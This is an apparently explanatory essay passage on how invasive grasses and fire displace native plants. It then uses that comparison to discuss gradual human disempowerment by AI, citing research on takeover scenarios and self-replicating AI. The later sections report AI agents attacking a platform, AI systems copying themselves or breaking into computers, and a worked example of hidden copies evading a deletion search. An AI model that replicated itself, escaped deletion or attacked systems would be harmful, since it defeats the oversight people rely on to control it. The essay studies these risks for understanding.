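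On land that converted after a fire, annual plants had often been spreading already. They covered an average of 12.3 percent of the ground before the fire, compared with 6.6 percent on burned land that did not convert. A fire may therefore finish a change that was well under way. People notice the grass afterwards because the fire draws their attention to it.

The fire maps cover mainly large fires, so some of the "unburned" land may have burned in small ones. But fires mapped in the same database made up 88 percent of the burned area in the records that Fusco and colleagues used, so the missing small fires are unlikely to change the main result. Land that did not burn could still have been damaged in other ways, and Smith and colleagues name past overgrazing, feral horses and climate change as likely contributors.

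This finding weakens the claim that grasses replace shrubs only when fires return too soon. It does not refute the cycle, since the grasses still make later fires more likely. It also means putting out fires will not be enough to save sagebrush.

More recent reports suggest that the invasion is still spreading, although their figures measure different things. KSJD (2025) reported in December that cheatgrass affects about 26 percent of Wyoming, or over 16 million acres. That includes land where sagebrush still grows, so it doesn't measure how much has become grassland. WyoFile's *Inside Wyoming's fight against cheatgrass* describes the whole sagebrush region as "vanishing" at more than a million acres a year. The US Geological Survey (USGS) gives a similar figure but makes the weaker claim that invasive grasses and wildfire "degrade" that area each year.

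Wyoming has about half of the best remaining sagebrush. Koshmrl (July 2026), in *Cheatgrass is invading the best sagebrush left in the West*, reported that scientists were searching there for the leading edge of the cheatgrass invasion, which is harder to detect by satellite than land where cheatgrass already dominates.

Early detection could matter a great deal. Orning, Tarbox and colleagues (2026), in *A regional simulation modeling framework for evaluating invasive annual grass management*, worked with land managers to simulate the invasion with and without treatment. In the simulations, treating land with moderate to high grass cover reduced complete conversion, but the grasses still became widely established in the best sagebrush. These results depend partly on experts' estimates of how fast the grasses spread and how well treatments work.

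### Buffelgrass in the desert, gamba grass in the savanna

In the Sonoran Desert of Arizona, buffelgrass (*Pennisetum ciliare*) threatens plants that evolved with little fire, including the giant saguaro cactus. Fusco and colleagues found that fire was more than three times as likely on invaded land as on nearby uninvaded land. But even without fire, buffelgrass transformed parts of the Santa Catalina Mountains within 20 years, according to *Assessing ecological uncertainty and simulation model sensitivity*.

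That study simulated the future of a desert park, and buffelgrass cover increased in every scenario. It spread faster when the model included fire. In some simulations, fire spread through the desert to the edge of the forest above, which has not happened historically. These are projections for one landscape, but they show how an invasion could harm plants in places the invader never occupies.

In northern Australia, gamba grass grows in savanna that already burns often. An invader that adds fuel there can make fires hotter as well as more frequent, and native trees that survive ordinary grass fires may not survive much hotter ones. *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a study of gamba grass, applies the term "grass-fire cycle" wherever the altered fires harm native species and help the invader.

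### Why fire differs from competition

A native plant can pass the test for coexistence described earlier and still disappear because of fire. For example, a slow-growing shrub might increase by 1 percent a year when it is rare among the grass, but lose nine-tenths of its population in each fire. With 300 years between fires, the population grows about twentyfold before each fire, so it roughly doubles from one fire to the next despite the losses. With 40 years between fires, it grows by only half, so each cycle leaves 15 percent of the number it started with, and two cycles leave about 2 percent.

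Competition is equally strong in both cases, and only the frequency of fire differs. This shrub needs about 230 years between fires to keep its numbers steady, while a shrub that increased by 5 percent a year would need 47 years.

The cycle can also allow two outcomes on the same land, which ecologists call alternative stable states. Where native plants are dense, little grass grows and fires are rare, so the natives stay dense. Where grass is dense, frequent fires keep the natives scarce. Removing some of the grass may then achieve little unless it opens up enough bare ground to stop fires from spreading.

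Fire also makes refuges less reliable, because it can spread into patches where the invader grows poorly. Suppose a shrub survives in five patches that each burn once in 40 years on average. If the patches burn independently, the chance that all five burn within a given 20 years is less than 1 percent. If every fire burns all five, the chance is 39 percent. Seeds also have to travel farther to reach the burned ground after a large fire.

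How often this happens is uncertain. Fires in the Hawaiian park have become much larger, but Fusco and colleagues found no clear effect of grasses on fire size across the United States. They suggest that firefighting near towns may hide such an effect. Some refuges also remain fairly safe. In an average year, less than 2 percent of sagebrush fires occur in the areas in the best condition, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Saving the Sagebrush Biome*. Native perennials resist fire better, and fewer people live nearby to start fires. If cheatgrass spreads into these areas, they could lose part of that protection.

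### Does the native vegetation come back?

Native plants can recover, but stopping the fires is often not enough. Mahood and colleagues visited 35 plots in northern Nevada, including 28 that had burned just once, between 4 and 32 years earlier. If the vegetation were recovering, native shrub cover and perennial grass cover should have increased with time since the fire, but neither did. Diversity was lowest where cheatgrass was densest.

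Mahood and colleagues conclude that competition from annual grasses will probably maintain the new vegetation even if people prevent further fires. Fire can thus remove the shrubs, and competition then stops them from returning. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study compared different plots instead of following the same ones for 32 years. A few natives, including the grass *Elymus elymoides* and some shrubs, occurred more often in the older burns.

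Satellite records support this. Smith and colleagues identified 4,229 square kilometres of land that annual grasses dominated in the early 1990s and that did not burn afterwards. Three decades later, the grasses still dominated more than 91 percent of that land.

The grasses are less likely to persist on newly invaded land. Of the land that converted without a recent fire, 62.5 percent changed back at least once, compared with 41.4 percent of land that converted after burning. Many of these reversals must have been temporary, since the area under annual grasses still grew by 66,456 square kilometres overall. Lasting recovery is more likely on cooler, wetter sites with plenty of native perennials, where earlier studies found that natives can largely outcompete cheatgrass after a fire.

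The effects of an invasive grass on the soil may also fade. In the Hawaiian park, molasses grass (*Melinis minutiflora*) altered the supply of soil nutrients in the 1990s, but this effect had disappeared 17 years later, according to The Conversation's *Impact of plant invasions decreases over time*. Other invaders may replace the grass, as the fire tree has been doing. Stephanie Yelenik, one of the researchers, suggested planting natives when the grass starts to die back, because "without further management we may not get native species back" (*Impacts of plant invasions become less robust over time* (2013)).

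Natural recovery also depends on which seeds survive. *Post-fire recovery in fire-sensitive tropical forests* found that surviving seed banks or a favourable local climate allowed some repeatedly burned sites to recover partially, while others turned into grassland or stopped developing towards forest.

Where no seeds remain, people have to bring them in or plant seedlings. *Living with exotic annual grasses* (2021) describes replanting invaded sagebrush country as so costly and difficult that managers have to choose where to attempt it. Volunteers and government agencies planted sagebrush seedlings by hand across parts of the 16,000 acres burned in Wyoming's largest fire of 2026 (Koshmrl 2026, *Restoring Wyoming's largest 2026 fire scar, one sagebrush seedling at a time*). Such planting can restore a population long before seed would arrive naturally, but it would be hard to repeat across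 millions of acres.

### Has any species died out worldwide?

None of these studies reports a global extinction caused by the grass-fire cycle, and Fusco and colleagues mention only "localized extinctions". The best-studied affected plants are widespread. Big sagebrush grows across much of the American West, and ʻōhiʻa grows on most of the main Hawaiian islands, so either could disappear from enormous areas and still survive elsewhere.

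The studies mostly measured fires, plant cover and the more common native species, so they provide only weak evidence that rarer species are safe. A search for extinctions would have to track plants with small ranges. Assessors might also list fire, rather than the grass, as the cause of an extinction.

The species most at risk are probably those that cannot resprout, have few living seeds in the soil, and have a range small enough to burn in one fire. Plants found only in Hawaii's lowland dry forests are strong candidates. Less than a tenth of the original forest remains, and fountain grass (*Pennisetum setaceum*) has invaded many of the fragments on the island of Hawaii. In the dry forest study described earlier, it was the invader most closely associated with native losses. If a species lives in only one of these fragments, a single fire could drive it extinct, unless some seeds survived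 or botanists had already planted it elsewhere.

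## Could competition from AI systems reduce human prospects slowly and unseen?

Some AI researchers think people could gradually lose control of their future as AI systems take over work, spending and decisions, without any attack or single disaster. A natural comparison is a native plant that slowly declines under an invader, and two recent articles use a version of it. Perrigo (2026) made the comparison in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* makes it in the headline, but none of the researchers quoted in the article do.

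Both articles are about AI that escapes human control. AI systems could also harm human prospects gradually without escaping, by doing what people do now, only better or more cheaply. That would be closer to competition between plants.

### A catastrophe without an attack

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" and rejected the usual picture of a malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. He thought the slow catastrophe could happen because machine learning would make people much better at getting "what we can measure". A hospital, for example, can measure how quickly it discharges patients more easily than how well they recover. An AI system trained on discharge speed could keep improving it while patients did worse. Christiano also warned that training could produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour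 that expand their own influence, as happens in economies and ecosystems. He expected these to end in sudden breakdowns, so only the first half of his account is about a slow loss.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by Andrew Critch, tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine causes it. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that would continue even if someone replaced any of the participants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length a 2023 passage in which Critch and Stuart Russell describe such a process. In their scenario, companies automate their internal decisions to act faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster too. Eventually the companies form a "production web" that supplies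 itself and needs neither human workers nor human customers, so they have no business reason to protect people.

In 2024 Critch estimated the additional chance of human extinction through a gradual handover of this kind at 50 percent, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. He offered this as a personal belief, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reached a similar conclusion by reasoning from evolution. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, defines "selfish" traits as those that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. An AI system can behave selfishly in this sense without intending anything, for example by helping engineers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well. Firms keep and copy whichever systems help them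 compete, and the influence of those systems could grow in ways that people cannot reverse.

In the fullest version of this worry, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government that needs educated taxpayers has a reason to build schools. If AI systems did the work instead, that reason would weaken, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked.

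### From losing work to losing influence

The process begins with ordinary business decisions. A firm that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI systems decide. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and run it day and night, without paying minimum wage or payroll tax. Employers and students who expect AI to take over a job also stop investing in training for it, so fewer people can do the job well when AI starts competing for it.

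Wages might rise for much of this period. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified simulation, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. If that is right, good pay in the early years is weak evidence about later wages.

Lower wages would then reduce people's influence as customers. Governments would collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Redistribution could replace the lost wages, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. AI could also replace many of the soldiers and police officers who might otherwise refuse an order. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it. The loss would be hard to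 undo because doing so would take money, political leverage and working institutions, all of which would have weakened together.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A simple calculation shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose the supply of land and energy is fixed, and that people and automated firms spend the same fraction of their incomes on it. People then get a share of the land and energy equal to their share of total income:

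| Total output | People's share of income | People's income | People's share of land and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 percent | 90 | 90 percent |
| 300 | 50 percent | 150 | 50 percent |
| 1,000 | 20 percent | 200 | 20 percent |
| 4,000 | 5 percent | 200 | 5 percent |

If people need 15 percent of the land and energy to feed and house themselves, they run short somewhere between the last two rows. In the last row, their income is still more than twice what it was at the start and total output is four times that of the row before, but land and energy cost four times as much.

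The assumptions are harsh, because people can build more power stations and governments can reserve farmland. The result also depends heavily on who owns the land. If people own it, they would receive the higher rents, and their share of income would fall less.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter path to the same outcome, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to live. Its flowchart shows how the steps could connect, but not how likely they are. It suggests that much of the prevention would have to happen late in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

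### Who would own the machines?

The main objection is that people own AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. But it argues that the convincing versions of the argument depend on either misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) or a few people gaining power over everyone else. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, people could have them invest on their behalf and live on the returns. It is also hard to see why political leaders with loyal AI advisers would let themselves lose power.

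Defenders of the argument reply that living on investments is risky. Many people own very little, and ordinary savers often cannot buy shares in fast-growing private companies. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments has no other income if a government seizes them or taxes them away. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

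One side compares human owners of AI to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, although the monarch has almost no say in how the government spends them, and human ownership of AI profits could become a similar formality. Sceptics answer that kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and several of his successors gave way because they feared something similar. This is a good reply to the idea that people would not see the change coming, but it doesn't show that they could stop it.

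The objection about ownership only partly answers the worry. If a few thousand owners kept control of AI systems while everyone else lost their income and leverage, humanity as a whole would not have lost power to machines, but most people's prospects would still be much worse.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens the decline, such as profits that pay for lobbying, but none that slows it. In the past, people have gone on strike, changed governments and fought over new technologies. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

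Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist, but they expect companies to find ways around costly rules and countries that limit AI to fall behind those that don't. The disagreement is about which kind of feedback is stronger, and nobody has measured that. Jedlička's argument is stronger against the claim that the loss would go unseen, since a society in open conflict over AI has clearly noticed it.

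*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether public understanding has already deteriorated too far for societies to notice misalignment and coordinate a response. Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, suggests that researchers at leading AI companies have an institutional interest in not engaging deeply with the gradual disempowerment argument. That may explain some of the silence, but it doesn't show that the argument is right.

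### Could AI systems spread by themselves?

Most alien plants remain in gardens and fields, where people decide which ones reproduce. Today's AI systems mostly run on computers that companies control, so they are more like cultivated plants than naturalized ones. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that this could change. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AI systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems reproduce and compete in an open environment without human control.

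*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of its researchers' reasoning, argues that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so a system that replicated efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. It would not have to be more intelligent than people. The rabies virus, for example, can manipulate the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. AI systems could also evolve much faster than plants, because they can pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves without waiting for lucky mutations.

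Imperfect attempts to control reproduction can make matters worse. Suppose a company has a million copies of an AI system, and ten of them have a quirk that hides them from the search the company uses to delete unwanted copies. Each search finds and deletes 99 percent of the others. After three searches, about one ordinary copy remains beside the ten hidden ones, so the share of copies with the quirk has risen from 0.001 percent to about 90 percent. If the hidden copies can reproduce and pass on the quirk, later searches will find almost nothing. The company can still control them if they cannot reproduce by themselves, or if it can switch off every computer they run on.

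The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* that selection by people need not favour selfish AI. Breeders have made dogs and cattle more docile, and AI companies may likewise select for obedience. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry wrote that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *What Does AI Want?*, he answers that it wants "nothing much". He and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

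Müller and his coauthors think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Farmers bred animals for milk or wool, which did not help the animals escape, whereas AI companies select for intelligence, which could help an AI system deceive them. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that developers can only judge complex systems by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without explicit instructions and in others by breaking into other computers, but conceded that this is not yet evolution.

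Perrigo treats the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that an AI escape could happen soon. The attack supports the view that people can lose control of AI agents. But it is poor evidence that AI systems are already spreading by themselves or competing with people for resources, because attacking is different from reproducing.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle and argue that governments should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. The version they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, recommends "cost-effective measures", so someone still has to judge how likely the danger is and how much a measure would help.

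Even perfect control over AI reproduction would not remove the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People sowed or planted much of New Zealand's alien vegetation as pasture and timber. These plants replaced native vegetation without having to spread on their own, because landowners profited from growing them. Obedient AI could replace human workers in the same way.

### What present figures can and cannot tell

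The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it had stayed near 60 percent of US output for more than a century. The US share has been falling in 2026. AI replacing workers could cause this, but so could other changes, such as companies raising prices faster than wages or a good year for industries that employ few people.

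Even the wear on equipment can lower the labour share. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to pay, 24 to profits and other income, and 16 to replacing worn-out equipment. Data centres then install chips that need replacing every few years, so replacement rises to 20 and total output to 104. The labour share drops from 60 to 57.7 percent, although nobody has lost any pay. Statisticians also disagree about how to count the earnings of the self-employed, so figures from different series can't safely be compared.

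Employment figures have similar problems. High interest rates or weak demand can cause layoffs that managers then attribute to AI. Steady total employment can also hide an effect of AI if firms have stopped hiring beginners. Pay and employment by age and occupation would be more informative than national totals, especially if they showed larger changes in jobs that AI can do than in similar jobs it can't.

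Data centres' electricity use is an imperfect measure of competition for energy. If they used 5 of a country's 100 units of electricity, and later 15 of 120, their share would rise from 5 to 12.5 percent, but everyone else's supply would also rise, from 95 units to 105. If the total stayed at 100, everyone else would lose 10 units. Households care about how much electricity they can afford. Much of the computing also serves people directly, for instance when they watch films or use a bank.

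Competition for land is even harder to detect in national totals. Data centres need little land compared with farms, so competition would probably show up first in the price of sites near power lines and water. If automated industry later needed vast solar farms, it could start to compete with food production.

None of these figures measures how much influence people have. People could work less and use a smaller share of the electricity while keeping firm control of their governments, or they could keep their jobs while AI systems made the important decisions.

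### Does the ecological comparison hold?

A delayed extinction needs a mechanism that makes later losses follow from changes that have already happened. Without one, the idea of a hidden loss could be attached to any technology. Some parts of the ecological mechanism have plausible human counterparts:

| In an invaded landscape | Possible counterpart for people | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuges where the invader grows poorly | Work, land and decisions that AI cannot take over or that laws reserve for people | Better AI or weaker laws could open them up |
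| A minimum amount of habitat, below which the native cannot recover | The income, skills and bargaining power that people need to change course | Nobody has shown where such a minimum lies, or that there is one |
| Old trees without seedlings | Experienced workers without successors | People can relearn skills from records, or from AI itself |
| A rising species count | Rising output | Growth may really be making people better off |

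Skills are the easiest of these to picture. If firms in a trade stop hiring beginners today, and its workers are evenly spread in age and have 40-year careers, half of today's workers will still be working in 20 years. Customers may notice nothing, because AI does the rest of the work. After 40 years, nobody with experience will be left to take over from the AI or check its work. This loss is easier to reverse than an extinction, though, because people can relearn a trade from books but can't regrow a plant without seeds or living tissue.

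The threshold for recovery could be political. A country that relies on AI for a tenth of its output can switch the systems off and suffer a bad recession, but if it relies on them for four-fifths, its government may keep full legal power to do so and never dare to use it. No law or vote would then mark the point of no return. Similarly, in the Levins model, a native species can fall below its threshold while still growing in many places. Ecologists can try to estimate the rates that determine that threshold, but the equivalent rates for AI are guesses.

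Refuges may also protect people less well than they protect plants and animals. Night geckos survived on a crumbly outcrop because the house gecko's toes could not grip the rock. But if AI can't do a job today because robots are clumsy, engineers will try to build better ones. A refuge that depends on a law, such as a rule that only a human judge may sentence a defendant, lasts as long as people want the law and can enforce it.

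Not all the differences make AI more dangerous. Tahiti's government declared miconia a noxious species more than fifty years after it was planted in a garden. People are arguing about AI while companies are still building it, and can tax it, restrict it or decide who owns it. But unlike miconia, AI has owners who profit from its spread. In the model by Catford and colleagues, an introduced plant eliminated native plants when people kept supplying its seed, and businesses have much stronger reasons to keep supplying AI than people have to keep supplying seed.

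Engineers can copy an AI system in minutes and improve every copy at once, whereas a tree takes years to set seed. Losses from AI competition might therefore appear sooner than losses from an invasive plant, which would make a long hidden delay less likely. But people would also have less time to respond, and a study of how well they compete with this year's systems may be of little use a year later.

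People can also trade with AI-run businesses, which native plants cannot do with an invader. Suppose a robot can repair 20 machines an hour and a person only two. If the robot's time is worth more in other work, its owner may still pay a person to do repairs, and both gain. But the owner will pay the person at most a tenth of what an hour of the robot's time is worth. If that hour is worth 100 dollars, the person can earn up to 10 dollars an hour. If cheap copies of the robot lower its value to one dollar, the person can earn no more than 10 cents. That is still better than no trade, but it won't pay for food whose price depends on scarce land and energy.

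### How much comfort is there in the plant record?

The plant record is reassuring about extinction. Thousands of alien plants have naturalized, but the recorded extinctions linked to them number in the dozens at most. The native plants most at risk each grow in one small area, while people live on every continent and can use a huge range of foods and materials. AI systems also need electricity and chips but no food, and such differences from a competitor's needs help species coexist. The plant record is therefore strong evidence against the view that a stronger competitor will automatically wipe out a weaker one.

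The record of few extinctions is much less reassuring about human prospects than about human survival. A native species reduced to a tenth of its former numbers counts as a survivor in that record, but the same decline among people would be a catastrophe. People could also survive in full numbers but lose any say over their future, which has no real equivalent in plants. The record also concerns only competitors. Introduced predators have done far worse damage, and an AI system that deliberately attacked people would be more like a predator than a competitor.

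Ecology also shows that an absence of visible loss proves little, because a native species can remain common for a century after its extinction has become inevitable. Likewise, a few years in which AI spreads and most people keep their jobs are only weak evidence for lasting coexistence over slow displacement. This warning applies to AI better than the reassurance does, because it depends on delay and not on how plants grow. It is a reason to look for a loss that is already inevitable, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Gilbert and Levine supported their forecast with measurements of seed and survival from a grassland, whereas the case for gradual disempowerment still consists mostly of arguments about incentives.

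### Early signs of a committed loss

Ecologists learn more about a forest's future from its seedlings than from its old trees. The human equivalent would be to measure whether people can still renew their skills and change course, in addition to how rich they are now. These measures would help to distinguish a committed loss from harmless change:

| What to measure | Warning sign | Reassuring sign |
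|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical income that food, housing and energy take up | It rises while output per person grows | It stays level or falls |
| Beginners trained for each expert who retires | Fewer than one across most skilled work | People leave some trades but enter others |
| Large spending and hiring decisions that AI makes without human review | The share rises and people rarely overturn one | People often overturn decisions without losing business |
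| Government revenue from ordinary people's pay and spending | It shrinks and voters win fewer changes in policy | It shrinks but voters still get their way |
| Cost of running an essential service without AI for a week | It rises with every trial | It stays affordable |

Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures. They would track AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend unsupervised, and AI's role in lobbying, which can turn economic power into political power. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, but this seems a weaker measure because laws were hard to read long before AI.

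Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to test what an AI model can do and also assess whether the whole system around it can evolve. Inspectors could check whether agents can copy themselves, whether the copies inherit changes, and whether the more successful ones spread. An AI system that met all three conditions would no longer be like a cultivated plant, whose reproduction people control.

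Trials without AI would probably be the most informative measure, just as researchers learned more from removing barred owls than from watching spotted owls decline. A hospital or a tax office could rely on human staff alone for a week every year and record what went wrong. Such trials would be expensive, and managers under competitive pressure would be tempted to skip them or make them easy. Christiano's warning about measurement applies to these indicators too, because an organization that has to report a good number may improve the number without keeping any real ability to work without AI.
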